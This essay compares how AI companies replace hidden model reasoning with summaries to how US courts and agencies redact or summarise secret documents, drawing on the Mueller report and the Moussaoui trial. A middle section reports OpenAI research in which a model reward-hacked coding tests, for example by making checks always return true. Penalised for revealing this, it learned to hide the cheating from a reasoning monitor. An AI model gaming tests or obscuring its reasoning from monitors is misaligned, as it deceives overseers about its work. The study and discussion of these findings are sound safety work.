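# What redaction practice teaches about releasing summaries of hidden model reasoning

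## Hidden reasoning and the summaries shown in its place

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model generates for its own use while working out an answer. The largest American AI companies keep this text from their customers and instead show a reasoning summary, a shorter account that a second model writes from the trace. Governments have long had much the same task. When a court or an intelligence agency cannot publish a whole document, it releases parts of it, or a summary, to readers who cannot check the original.

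Getting models to write out their steps began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding "Let's think step by step" before a model's answer raised scores on mathematics tests by as much as 340%, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council. Developers then trained models to do this without being prompted. OpenAI did so with its o1 model in September 2024, and from the start it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

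An invented example gives the flavour of such a text. A customer asks an online shop's AI assistant for a refund on a kettle, and before replying the model writes:

> The customer wants a refund on the kettle. My instructions allow 30 days from delivery. The order record has delivery on 3 March and today is 7 April, so it's been 35 days, which is too late. But the courier's log has 9 March, which makes it 29 days. I can't tell which is right. The instructions also let staff extend the limit to 45 days for anyone who threatens to dispute the charge, and I shouldn't mention that. I'll go with the order record and decline.

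The summary on the customer's screen might run:

> I compared the delivery date with the shop's 30-day refund policy and found that the request came too late.

Real traces are usually much longer. OpenAI says they run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release

The companies state their rules most precisely in their guides for outside developers, who build products on a model through its programming interface. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers the Claude models, Claude writes a reasoning trace and a different model summarizes it. The summary streams to the developer before the answer, but Claude never receives it. The developer also receives the full trace in encrypted form, and the developer's software sends it back, still encrypted, at the next turn so that Claude can continue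 from it.

No display setting returns the raw reasoning text. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, also return no summary unless the developer requests one. Anthropic charges for every token of the full trace either way. A developer who asks Claude to set out its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

OpenAI's practice is similar. It does not expose the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra or its other hosted reasoning models. Developers get a summary only if they request one, and may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI. In the company's sample output, the user asks for the capital of France, and the summary is about seventy words on keeping the answer brief. It is written in the first person, so it reads like the model's own notes.

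Google returns only the final answer unless the developer turns on thought summaries. According to *Gemini thinking*, it bills for the full thoughts but outputs only a summary of them. A more recent Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, extends the list of models to Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes the same policy.

People who use the chat apps rather than the programming interface are in the same position. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed the main providers in March 2026 and found that the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace to both app users and developers.

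Many of the models with readable traces are open-weight, meaning their makers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run these models and read everything they write. OpenAI cannot withhold the traces of its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, so it advises developers on how to use them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) offers developers the raw text for analysis and safety research but tells them not to show it to their own users.

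### Why the companies hide the trace

When OpenAI launched o1, it justified hiding the model's reasoning by citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for misbehaviour, in an announcement quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI later told developers that they see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety", and did not mention competitive advantage.

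Competitive advantage mainly means protection against distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models the same month, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The journal lists chain-of-thought processes among what the three laboratories were extracting from Claude.

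The counts are Anthropic's own, but the threat is clearly real. A trace shows the working behind an answer, so hiding it removes the most instructive part of the output. This cannot stop distillation, since a rival can still train on the answers. OpenAI discards even encrypted traces when a developer moves a conversation to another organisation or to a less capable model, and cites distillation as a reason.

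A reasoning trace can contain harmful content even when the final answer does not. If a user asks for help with a dangerous chemical, the model may write out some of the chemistry before it decides to refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss guide recommends a summariser that also reviews the text and blocks such material.

The same guide warns about confidential material. A trace restates whatever is in the model's context, including the instructions a business has written for its assistant, like the 45-day exception in the kettle example. An agent that opens files or customer records during a task can also copy private data into its trace.

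User experience is a good reason to provide summaries, and some readers would want them even if nobody had anything to hide. Chen and colleagues showed nine experienced users of such models a trace with errors in it and asked them to find and explain the faults. Several called the text too long, repetitive or badly organised, and four could not follow how premises led to conclusions because the model kept doubling back.

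### What happened when OpenAI penalised bad thoughts

The remaining argument for hiding the trace is that the model should face no pressure to make it look presentable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports the experiment behind this argument, in which reasoning models were trained at OpenAI on programming tasks. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, here for code that passes a set of automatic tests. Models trained this way often find ways to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

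One of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time had found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. It could make the program quit before all the tests had run, or raise an error that skipped them. Its reasoning traces described this kind of cheating very openly. In one trace, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be "Hard", and that it could "fudge" by making a verification function always return true. OpenAI gives "Let's hack" as another example of this openness.

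Baker and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o, to monitor the first for cheating. When GPT-4o could read the trace along with the model's actions, it caught 95% of the cases in which the model used either of the two common hacks, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and final outputs. About 77% of its flags matched a known hack with the trace, compared with 81% without, so false alarms were only slightly more common.

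Because the trace revealed cheating so reliably, the team tried penalizing a less advanced model for writing about it. They made the monitor's verdict on the trace part of the reward. At first, the model became more capable without cheating more. As training went on, it learned to write traces that looked innocent to the monitor while still cheating at a significant rate.

A penalty on the reasoning trace falls if the model stops cheating or just stops mentioning that it cheats. Both lower the penalty equally, so training favours whichever is easier to learn.

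A company that shows users raw traces needs those traces to comply with its usage policies, and the direct way to ensure that is to train the model for it. That training would put the same kind of pressure on the traces. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest having a second model write summaries for users. Only the summaries would then have to be polite and follow policy, and the company's monitors could still read the original, unrestricted traces.

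But the experiment shows only the harm of training on the trace, not of publishing it. A company could in principle release raw traces, accept the embarrassment, and still not train on them. The case for hiding traces therefore depends on the claim that companies wouldn't accept the embarrassment for long. That claim is plausible, but it is about companies' resolve, so an experiment on a model can't settle it.

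Later work suggests that the trace is more reliable than the 2025 result alone would indicate, as long as nobody trains against it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports on 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it observes. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor through their traces, and models that reasoned longer were easier still. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a penalty on the trace, did not noticeably reduce monitorability at current scales. OpenAI cautions that this last finding comes from only two training runs and might not hold for much larger ones. Monitorability was very poor on one task, which tests whether reasoning about flattering the user is visible.

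OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* has since reported that models have trouble controlling what they write in their traces. OpenAI considers this limitation good, as the title says. It makes it harder for a model to keep something out of its trace.

### What users lose

None of this helps the user, who sees only an answer and a paragraph of summary. Willison, a developer who builds on language models, was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's 2024 decision to hide the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues more broadly that lawyers, doctors and programmers use these models for work with real consequences, and that they, like the auditors who evaluate a model after release, lose a record they could have inspected. The essay added in June 2025 that no tool existed for testing whether a summary was faithful to its trace. Researchers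 have since begun to compare the two.

Eight of the nine users Chen and colleagues recruited said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. The sample is too small and enthusiastic to support conclusions about ordinary customers, but it does suggest that the people best able to use a trace would use it. Debugging is an everyday reason to examine a model's reasoning. Google advises developers to study thought summaries when a model gives an unexpected result, which is reasonable, though a summary may leave out the mistake that caused the problem.

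In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that o3 and o4-mini often returned no reasoning summary even when they had requested one, especially just before the model called a tool. A reply in the thread described the gaps in o3's summaries as known and expected under certain conditions, and promised improvements.

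In Baker and colleagues' study, a monitor that saw only what a model did and said caught 60% of the hacks, while one that read the trace caught 95%. These are roughly the positions of a customer who sees no reasoning and the company, which reads the trace. A customer with a summary is presumably somewhere in between, depending on what the summariser kept. Similarly, OpenAI's December 2025 study found that when researchers asked a model follow-up questions about its own conduct, the new trace was more informative to a monitor than the new answer. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user".

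The essay proposes different levels of access rather than making every trace public. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get auditable records. This seems the most promising argument for critics to make, because it mostly accepts the companies' worry about copying. Unlike someone using a fraudulent account, a bank or a regulator can sign a contract and be held responsible for a leak.

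### Deleting and rewriting

A holder of a secret text can release a version of it in two quite different ways. Redaction removes chosen passages and leaves the rest in its original words. A summary replaces all the words. The end of the kettle trace, with a redaction, would look like this:

> But the courier's log has 9 March, which makes it 29 days. Which is right? I can't tell. [Passage removed.] Go with the order record. Decline.

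From the redacted version, the customer can tell that the shop is withholding something, and roughly where. The customer also sees the second delivery date and can ring the courier. The summary hides the exception just as well, but it also leaves out the date, and its single smooth sentence gives the reader no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Redaction can also mislead if the removed passage qualified something that stays in. But it keeps the author's own words, whereas someone else chooses every word of a summary and could introduce an error with each one.

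Anthropic provides summaries of its models' reasoning, and it also sometimes returns a "redacted_thinking" block when it withholds part of the reasoning for safety. The block's contents are encrypted, so a developer can tell that reasoning was withheld but can't read it.

Redaction would often be enough for harmful or private passages, but it does very little to prevent copying. A rival who wants to train on Claude's reasoning is interested in how the whole argument develops rather than in any particular secret, and a trace with a few redactions still shows that. A company that fears this kind of copying, known as distillation, has to rewrite or withhold nearly everything. This, more than safety, explains why the companies settled on summaries.

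Such a summary should be judged on whether it is faithful, safe and auditable. Faithfulness has two parts. Support is the share of the summary's statements that the hidden source confirms. Material coverage is the share of the source's decision-relevant facts that the summary reports, and an omitted fact is material if knowing it would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. The kettle summary has full support, because its only statement matches what the model wrote, but it fails on material coverage because it omits the courier's date, which would put the customer inside the limit. A summary can be faithful to the trace even if the trace is not a true record of how the model reached its answer, and Baker and colleagues leave open whether it is.

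A summary is safe if it reveals nothing, either alone or combined with other releases, that the holder has good reason to protect. The kettle summary is safe because it keeps the 45-day exception secret. But the exception is also material, because a customer who knew about it would act differently, so no summary could be both complete and safe on that fact. The summary also left out the courier's date, although omitting it protected nobody.

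A summary is auditable if someone other than its publisher can compare it with the unaltered source. Only the few outside reviewers a company chooses to admit can do that for the summaries that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now release. Developers who use Claude already receive the full trace with every response that involves reasoning, but it is encrypted and they have no key, so storage is hardly the obstacle.

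## How the US government releases a sensitive document: the Mueller report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide for themselves what to leave out of a reasoning summary, but a US government agency that withholds part of a document has to give a legal reason, and a judge can overrule it. In 2019 the Department of Justice released two versions of Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Attorney General William Barr first described the report in a four-page letter, and 25 days later he released the report itself with passages blacked out. A federal judge examined both, so we can directly compare a summary and a redaction of the same document.

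### The rules for withholding

The government classifies some information before anybody asks for it. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, an authorised official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) adds that the information must belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans, foreign relations, or intelligence sources and methods. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The lowest level of classification is Confidential. Information is Secret if the damage could be "serious" and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Officials mark each portion of a document separately, so a Secret paragraph can sit between two unclassified ones.

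The order also requires whoever classifies information to set a date or event for declassifying it, usually within 10 years and sometimes up to 25. Records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years, with exceptions for especially sensitive material. Members of the public can ask for a review before then.

The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, applies to both classified and unclassified records. Anyone may request a record, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, Exemption 5 covers internal advice, Exemption 6 covers personal privacy, and Exemption 7 covers law-enforcement records whose release would cause certain kinds of harm. The agency has to prove that an exemption applies. In fiscal year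 2017, agencies processed 823,222 requests and granted 21.9% of them in full. Requesters filed only 651 lawsuits that year, so hardly any of these decisions reach a judge.

When part of a document is exempt from disclosure, the agency can delete that part but must release "any reasonably segregable portion" of the rest. The requester therefore receives the original text with deletions rather than a summary. The agency can withhold non-exempt text only if it is so entangled with exempt text that redaction would leave only meaningless fragments.

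In 2016 Congress added a test of foreseeable harm. An agency may withhold a passage only if it reasonably expects disclosure to harm the interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Under this test, the shop in the kettle example could not hide its 45-day exception just by calling it internal. It would have to reasonably expect some harm, such as customers making empty threats to get the longer limit.

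In the Act's early years, requesters had to argue about documents they had never seen. An agency would swear that everything fell under some exemption, and the judge had to go through the papers to check. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, required agencies to produce an index tying each withheld record or passage to the exemption claimed for it. According to Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, each entry in a Vaughn index must give a specific reason. Perlin cites complaints that many entries have become boilerplate, and that the parties therefore argue about whether the index is detailed enough rather than whether the secrecy is justified.

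A judge who doubts the index can read the full document in private, which lawyers call in camera review. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not use this power to second-guess classification. Congress reversed the ruling a year later, over President Ford's veto, and told judges to decide every exemption claim afresh. But a congressional committee's report asked them to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about classified records, and judges have relied on that phrase ever since. They usually accept a reasonably specific statement without reading the document, unless something in the record contradicts it or points to bad faith.

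An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, on the ground that a yes or no would itself reveal a secret. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Schulhofer points out that it leaves the judge with no known document to read. Courts have allowed it even when they found the agency's reasons hard to believe. The Justice Department could not have used it for Mueller's report, because Barr confirmed on 22 March 2019 that the report had arrived.

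### Barr's four-page letter

The Department's regulations required Mueller to give the attorney general a confidential report explaining whom he had charged, whom he had not, and why. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the report on the day Barr received it. Two days later, on 24 March, Barr wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate judiciary committees and made the letter public. ABC News' *Read* (2019) reproduces the letter.

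On Russia, Barr wrote that Mueller had not found any conspiracy or coordination between the Trump campaign and the Russian government. He accurately quoted the report's statement that the investigation "did not establish that members of the Trump Campaign conspired or coordinated" with Russia, but he left out the first half of the sentence. There, Mueller wrote that Russia had worked to get Trump elected because it expected to benefit, and that the campaign expected to gain from material the Russians had stolen and released. Barr also left out Mueller's caution that "did not establish" does not mean there was no evidence. He did mention several offers of help to the campaign from people linked to Russia.

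The other half of the report concerned whether Trump had obstructed the investigations. Barr correctly told Congress that Mueller had reached no conclusion either way, and he quoted Mueller's statement that the report "does not exonerate" the president. But he left out Mueller's reasons, which were that Department policy forbade charging a sitting president and that it would be unfair to accuse someone who could not then answer in court. Barr wrote only of "difficult issues" of law and fact, which suggests that the evidence was too evenly balanced to decide. He then added his own finding, made with his deputy, Rod Rosenstein, that the evidence was insufficient to show a crime.

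Readers soon misattributed that finding to the report. Even Henderson (2021), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the later lawsuit, writes that Barr told Congress the report itself had found the evidence insufficient, although the letter plainly presents that judgment as Barr's and Rosenstein's. If a summariser adds an opinion to a summary, some readers will probably attribute it to the source, even if the text clearly marks it as the summariser's.

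The letter does well on support, since nearly every statement in it either matches something in the report or is openly Barr's own view. It fails on material coverage, because someone who knew why Mueller had declined to decide, or what came before the quoted half-sentence, could easily have formed a different view of the president's conduct.

### Mueller's complaint and Barr's defence

Mueller (2019), in *Letter to AG Barr from Special Counsel Robert Mueller*, objected on 27 March that Barr's letter "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of the work of Mueller's office, and that the public was now confused about critical parts of the results.

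Mueller also had a replacement ready in the introductions and executive summaries of the report's two volumes. His office had told the Department on 5 March, and again a few hours before Barr's letter went out, that these gave an accurate account. On 25 March it sent them to the Department with redactions already marked for grand jury material, decisions not to prosecute and anything related to a case still in court. Mueller asked Barr to publish them immediately, without waiting for the rest of the report.

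Barr did not, and instead wrote to Congress again, objecting to people calling his earlier letter a summary of the report. He maintained that it gave only the "principal conclusions" and that he had never presented it as "an exhaustive recounting". He also said he did not want to release the report piecemeal.

This defence is partly right. A court clerk can announce a verdict without summarising the trial, and Congress urgently wanted to know whether Mueller would charge anyone else. Barr could not have published the full report that weekend, because disclosing grand jury evidence can be a crime. But a verdict is decided by the people who heard the case, and on obstruction Mueller had declined to give one, so Barr gave his own. Barr had also written that he would "summarize the principal conclusions", and his letter described the report's structure, quoted from it and characterised its evidence.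 Most readers would call that a summary. They had nothing else to rely on for 25 days, although the Department had held a version in Mueller's own words since the morning after Barr's letter.

The delay before the report's release did as much damage as the wording of Barr's letter. An incomplete account does little harm if the full text follows within the hour. Users who see only a summary of a model's hidden reasoning are worse off than Barr's readers, because no fuller text will follow.

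### A reason on every redaction

Barr released the report on 18 April, after a press conference at which he repeated his account of its conclusions. Each blacked-out passage carried one of four labels: grand jury, investigative technique, harm to an ongoing matter, or personal privacy. On 6 May, according to EPIC, the Department supplied a version marked with the specific exemptions it claimed. Some of the codes were quite detailed; for example, "(b)(6)/(b)(7)(C)-2" marked private information about someone Mueller had investigated but not charged.

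In effect, the Department had printed its withholding index on the document. A reader could see where each redaction was, roughly how long it was, and what kind of reason the Department gave for it. A senior lawyer in the Department's information office explained the categories further in sworn declarations.

Because each redaction was labeled with a reason, people outside the Department could also tell which passages to ask about again when a reason expired. The Department had withheld some passages about Roger Stone, a Trump adviser, while he was awaiting trial. After the trial, EPIC asked the court for a fresh review. The judge declined to order one at that point, but the Department released the Stone material in 2020.

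The Justice Department's lawyers handled grand jury evidence with some care. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. Walton (2020) records in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice* that when a witness had given the same information to a grand jury and in an ordinary interview with investigators, the Department left the information in and hid only the fact that the witness had testified. It always removed direct quotations from the grand jury transcript.

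A reasoning summary could follow the same practice. If the kettle shop does not want customers to know that it can read the courier's internal log, it can conceal the log and still report that a second record gives a later delivery date.

### Why Judge Walton read the full report

EPIC and Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed reporter, both sued for the unredacted text, and Judge Reggie Walton heard their cases together. A judge would ordinarily have relied on the Department's declarations, but on 5 March 2020 Walton refused to.

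Walton's reasons mostly concerned Barr's letter. Law & Crime printed passages in which Walton expressed "grave concerns about the objectivity of the process" leading up to the April release and remarked that Barr had offered his summary of a 381-page report only two days after receiving it. The Press Herald reported that the judge could not reconcile some of Barr's public statements with Mueller's findings and wrote of a "lack of candor" that put Barr's credibility in doubt. emptywheel's *Questioning Bill Barr's “No Collusion” Propaganda* identifies the omissions that Walton relied on: the many links between Trump's circle and Russians, and the reason Mueller had made no decision on obstruction. Walton concluded that he could not accept the redactions without the court's "independent verification" and ordered the Department to hand over the full text.

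The Department objected that Walton had blamed the wrong people. A spokeswoman said that career lawyers had reviewed the report under the Freedom of Information Act and that Barr had played no role in that review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge who critiqued Barr upholds redactions in Mueller-FBI witness interviews*. The objection is reasonable, and a misleading letter does not prove that any particular redaction is wrong. But Walton worried that the lawyers might have shaped their justifications to fit what Barr, their boss, had already told the country. His remedy was mild. In March 2020 he stopped accepting the Department's justifications on trust, but he did not order any redacted text released.

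To meet the legal threshold for this, the plaintiffs needed "tangible evidence of bad faith", according to Above the Law's *Judge Walton When It Comes to Bill Barr Trust but Verify* (2020), and people asking for secret documents rarely have any. These plaintiffs had two pieces of evidence. Mueller had complained in writing about Barr's summary, and the redacted report kept enough of the original wording for Walton to check the summary against it.

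Claude does not see the summary of its reasoning, so it cannot object as Mueller did, and its users get no redacted trace to compare with it. If outside reviewers had to wait for evidence of bad faith before checking summaries, they would probably never start. A company that wants its summaries to be auditable would have to let reviewers routinely compare some of them with their traces.

### Which redactions fell

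Walton received the full report on 30 March 2020. He compiled a spreadsheet of questions about particular redactions, and the Department answered them in writing under seal. In September he questioned its lawyers at a closed hearing without the plaintiffs present, and he ruled on 30 September.

Walton upheld most of the Department's redactions, including those protecting grand jury material, intelligence sources, investigative techniques, pending cases and personal privacy. He also accepted its "mosaic" argument for withholding some FBI file numbers, which holds that harmless details can be damaging when combined. He found that the Department had released everything it could reasonably separate from the protected material.

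Walton rejected every redaction that depended on Exemption 5 alone. That exemption protects advice and deliberation before a decision, so that officials can be frank with one another. The Department had used it to hide Mueller's explanations of why he had not charged certain people. But Walton pointed out that Mueller had made these decisions himself and had written the passages afterward to explain them. The Department published the passages in November 2020.

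Leopold and BuzzFeed appealed over the privacy redactions about people Mueller had investigated but not charged. Three D.C. Circuit judges then read the report themselves. Henderson found that the redacted passages about possible campaign offences contained no facts that were not already public elsewhere in the report. Redacting these passages protected hardly any privacy and hid how Mueller had applied the law, so the court ordered their release. It let the Department withhold passages about possible false statements because they contained new and highly stigmatising facts. Walton set a deadline of 25 February 2022 for the last disclosures, almost three years after the report came out.

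So judges who read the whole text found the redactions mostly sound, while Walton had found the letter badly misleading. One case can't establish a general rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The lawyers had to justify each redaction under a specific exemption and could expect a judge to review it. Barr chose which conclusions to report and how to describe them, without having to justify any omission.

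The redactions that judges overturned all hid Mueller's reasoning about decisions he had already made. American law has long treated such reasoning differently from the discussion that comes before a decision. In a 1975 case that Judge Walton relied on, the Supreme Court held that the public has a strong interest in the reasons an agency acted on, but only a slight interest in reasons it considered and dropped.

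A reasoning trace contains both kinds of material. Much of it resembles the discussion that Exemption 5 protects. Baker and colleagues argue against pressuring a model to make this reasoning look presentable, and their argument would apply to officials' discussions too. The reasons the model finally acted on look more like Mueller's explanations, so under this approach they belong in the summary.

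The kettle example shows a limit to the analogy. The shop's assistant considered the courier's date and set it aside, so under the Supreme Court's distinction the date would be of slight interest, although it matters to the customer. A rule for reasoning summaries would have to cover discarded evidence as well as adopted reasons, at least where the evidence could have changed the outcome.

### When the reason is national security

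None of the disputed redactions in Mueller's report depended on Exemption 1, which covers classified records. The Department protected its intelligence sources through a separate statute, and Walton upheld those redactions. The system of checks is weakest for classified records, because judges doubt their ability to predict what would harm national security.

Perlin describes a case that began in 1981, when the *Washington Post* asked the Department of Defense for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran. The dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents. Seven years into the lawsuit, an outside expert appointed by the court read a sample and raised doubts about some of the secrecy claims. The Department looked again and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news story. Neither the Department's sworn statements nor its Vaughn index had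 shown that it was withholding a published article.

Perlin cites an earlier study of the federal trial court in Washington, which found that requesters won even a partial victory in only six of 163 decisions on classified records from 1974 to 2012. A low success rate could mean that the government is usually right, so Perlin looked for a way to test whether judges were weighing the government's explanations at all.

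The test used 106 rulings on Exemption 1 issued after Obama's 2009 order. Perlin took every relevant case from outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it, then scored the government's sworn declarations from 0 to 3 without looking at who had won. A declaration scored 0 if it only asserted, say, that a record contained intelligence sources and methods. To score 3, it had to describe a concrete harm and explain how disclosure would cause it. Borderline declarations got the higher score. Ten Yale students also graded a random set, and their average for each declaration matched Perlin's.

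| Quality of the declaration | Rulings | Government upheld | Undecided or sent back | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

The government won about three-quarters of the time even when its declaration was clearly inadequate. Perlin found no statistically significant relationship between the quality of a declaration and the result, even after controlling for the level of classification, the judges' political background and whether they had read the documents in camera. Perlin concludes that most courts rubber-stamp the government's claims.

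That is a slightly stronger claim than the numbers support. The government's win rate was nine percentage points higher with the best declarations than with the worst, and with only 21 rulings in the worst group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. One person did nearly all the scoring. Some of the withheld records were no doubt rightly secret, even if the government defended them lazily.

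The most informative figure is probably the number of cases that judges sent back or left undecided. A judge who receives an empty explanation can ask for a better one without harming national security, so the judge doesn't have to choose between exposing a secret and accepting the claim. In the 21 rulings on clearly inadequate declarations, at most three judges asked for a better explanation.

Schulhofer is somewhat more hopeful, because he finds that American judges have forced the release of important national security information surprisingly often. But he agrees that they defer too much to officials. He argues that officials have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, and that judges are well placed to weigh the value of openness even if they lack military expertise. He also criticizes the usual standard, under which judges accept an agency's declaration unless something in the record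 contradicts it, because a requester who has never seen the document can seldom supply the contradiction.

A dispute related to the Mueller report suggests what judges miss when they don't read the withheld document themselves. A watchdog group had requested a memo written for Barr about whether Trump had obstructed justice, and the Department swore that the memo was advice leading up to a decision. Judge Amy Berman Jackson read it in camera. Above the Law's *Judge Amy Berman Jackson Delivers Epic Benchslap in Mueller FOIA Suit* (2021) reports that she found the sworn statements so inconsistent with the evidence that they were "not worthy of credence". A unanimous appeals court later upheld her ruling, according to The Hill's *Evening Report*.

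Perlin proposes making agencies state the probability that disclosure would damage national security. Officials might then think harder before claiming a harm, and judges would have a specific estimate to question. But an agency could paste in the same percentage every time, as it now does with stock sentences, unless judges sometimes read the documents to check.

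## Summaries that replace secret evidence at trial: the Moussaoui case

A person who loses a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit goes without a document, but a criminal defendant who cannot use a secret document may go to prison or be executed. The government must therefore meet stricter requirements under American law to withhold a document from a defendant. The law also allows prosecutors to provide a summary in place of the original.

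### What the 1980 Act allows

The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (CIPA, 1980) sets the US rules for handling classified information in criminal cases. According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Moussaoui* (2010), Congress originally aimed it at "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges.

Prosecutors can propose a substitution at two stages. The first is discovery, when they have to hand over material that could help the defence. A judge may let them delete classified passages or replace a document with either a summary or a statement admitting what it would tend to prove. For example, if a secret cable shows that the defendant was in Cairo on a certain day, the prosecution could admit that he was. Prosecutors can make this request to the judge alone. The judge is then the only person outside the government who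 can compare the summary with the original, although the court keeps the government's written request under seal in case of an appeal.

The second stage comes before trial, after the defence has given notice of the secrets it expects to reveal. The judge decides in writing which items the defence may use. Prosecutors can then offer a summary or an admission instead, and the judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. Defence lawyers with security clearances may already have the original, so they can argue about what the summary leaves out.

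Congress did not expect a substitution to match the original evidence perfectly. The committee that settled the bill's final text wrote that a defendant might lose "insignificant tactical advantages". The test is whether the substitution omits anything material that would help the defence.

If the judge rejects the substitution, the government can still keep the information secret if the attorney general formally objects to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defence to reveal it and must normally dismiss the charges. If dismissal would not serve justice, the judge can choose a milder remedy, such as dropping some of the charges, deciding a disputed point against the government or striking a witness's testimony. The government may appeal before the remedy takes effect, and if it loses, it can still choose to disclose the information.

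### Three witnesses in secret custody

Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, was in custody on 11 September 2001. Federal agents had arrested him in Minnesota that August, after he made his flight instructor suspicious. Prosecutors charged him with six conspiracies connected to the attacks and sought the death penalty on four of them. Moussaoui argued that he belonged to al Qaeda but had no part in the September plot, and was meant for a later operation.

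The United States had since captured men with inside knowledge of the plot. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that three of them could help Moussaoui, at least in avoiding a death sentence. In 2003 she ordered the government to let his lawyers question them by video link. The government refused and offered written statements instead.

The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Moussaoui* (2004) describes the source of these statements. Interrogators had written up the witnesses' answers in highly classified reports for military and intelligence readers. The government compiled the parts about Moussaoui and the attacks into summaries, which it gave to those of his lawyers who had security clearances. Prosecutors then used the summaries to draft the substitutions that a jury would hear.

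Brinkema compared the summaries with the reports in the defence's absence and was "impressed with the accuracy" of the summaries. But she could not tell whether the reports themselves accurately recorded what the witnesses had said. The reports had no quotation marks, so she also could not tell which sentences were verbatim.

She also faulted the prosecutors' draft substitutions for not mentioning that they combined statements made over several months. The substitution for the first witness, known as Witness A, omitted statements he had made in Moussaoui's favour and included at least one incriminating inference that did not come from his statements. It therefore failed on both coverage and support, although the summaries it was based on were accurate.

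Brinkema rejected all the substitutions. Both sides were willing to have her dismiss the case. The government was willing because dismissal would get it to the appeals court fastest. Instead, she ruled out the death penalty and barred prosecutors from arguing that Moussaoui was involved in the September attacks or knew of them.

### How the appeals court wanted the statements compiled

The Fourth Circuit borrowed its test from CIPA, which did not strictly apply because Moussaoui wanted access to witnesses rather than documents. In September 2004 the court agreed with Brinkema that the witnesses mattered and that the government's substitutions were inadequate. But it rejected her conclusion that no substitution could be adequate, and it lifted her sanctions.

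The court answered doubts about the reports by saying that the interrogators had "a profound interest in obtaining accurate information", since they were trying to prevent attacks and catch other members of al Qaeda. This is a fair reason to expect the reports to be accurate but a much weaker reason to expect them to be complete, because an interrogator trying to prevent the next attack has little use for information that Moussaoui was left out of the last one. The court conceded in a footnote that interrogators passed on only what had foreign intelligence value, so the reports could have omitted a witness's statement that cleared Moussaoui. It thought this unlikely and saw no evidence that it had happened. Judge Roger Gregory, who dissented in part, was surely right to reply that with everything so secret, it was "a mystery" how such evidence could ever come before the court.

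The court had the defence begin compiling the new substitutions by marking the passages it wanted from the summaries. Prosecutors could then object or ask for further passages. Brinkema would rule on disputes and assemble the result, keeping the exact words of the summaries as far as possible. Only Moussaoui could put the statements before the jury. Prosecutors could add a passage if the defence's selection would otherwise mislead, but they could not add incriminating passages just to balance favourable ones.

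Brinkema was also to tell the jury that the statements drew on weeks or months of questioning, and that members of the prosecution team had contributed to the process. She could say that the conditions were designed to produce truthful answers, but not that the answers were true.

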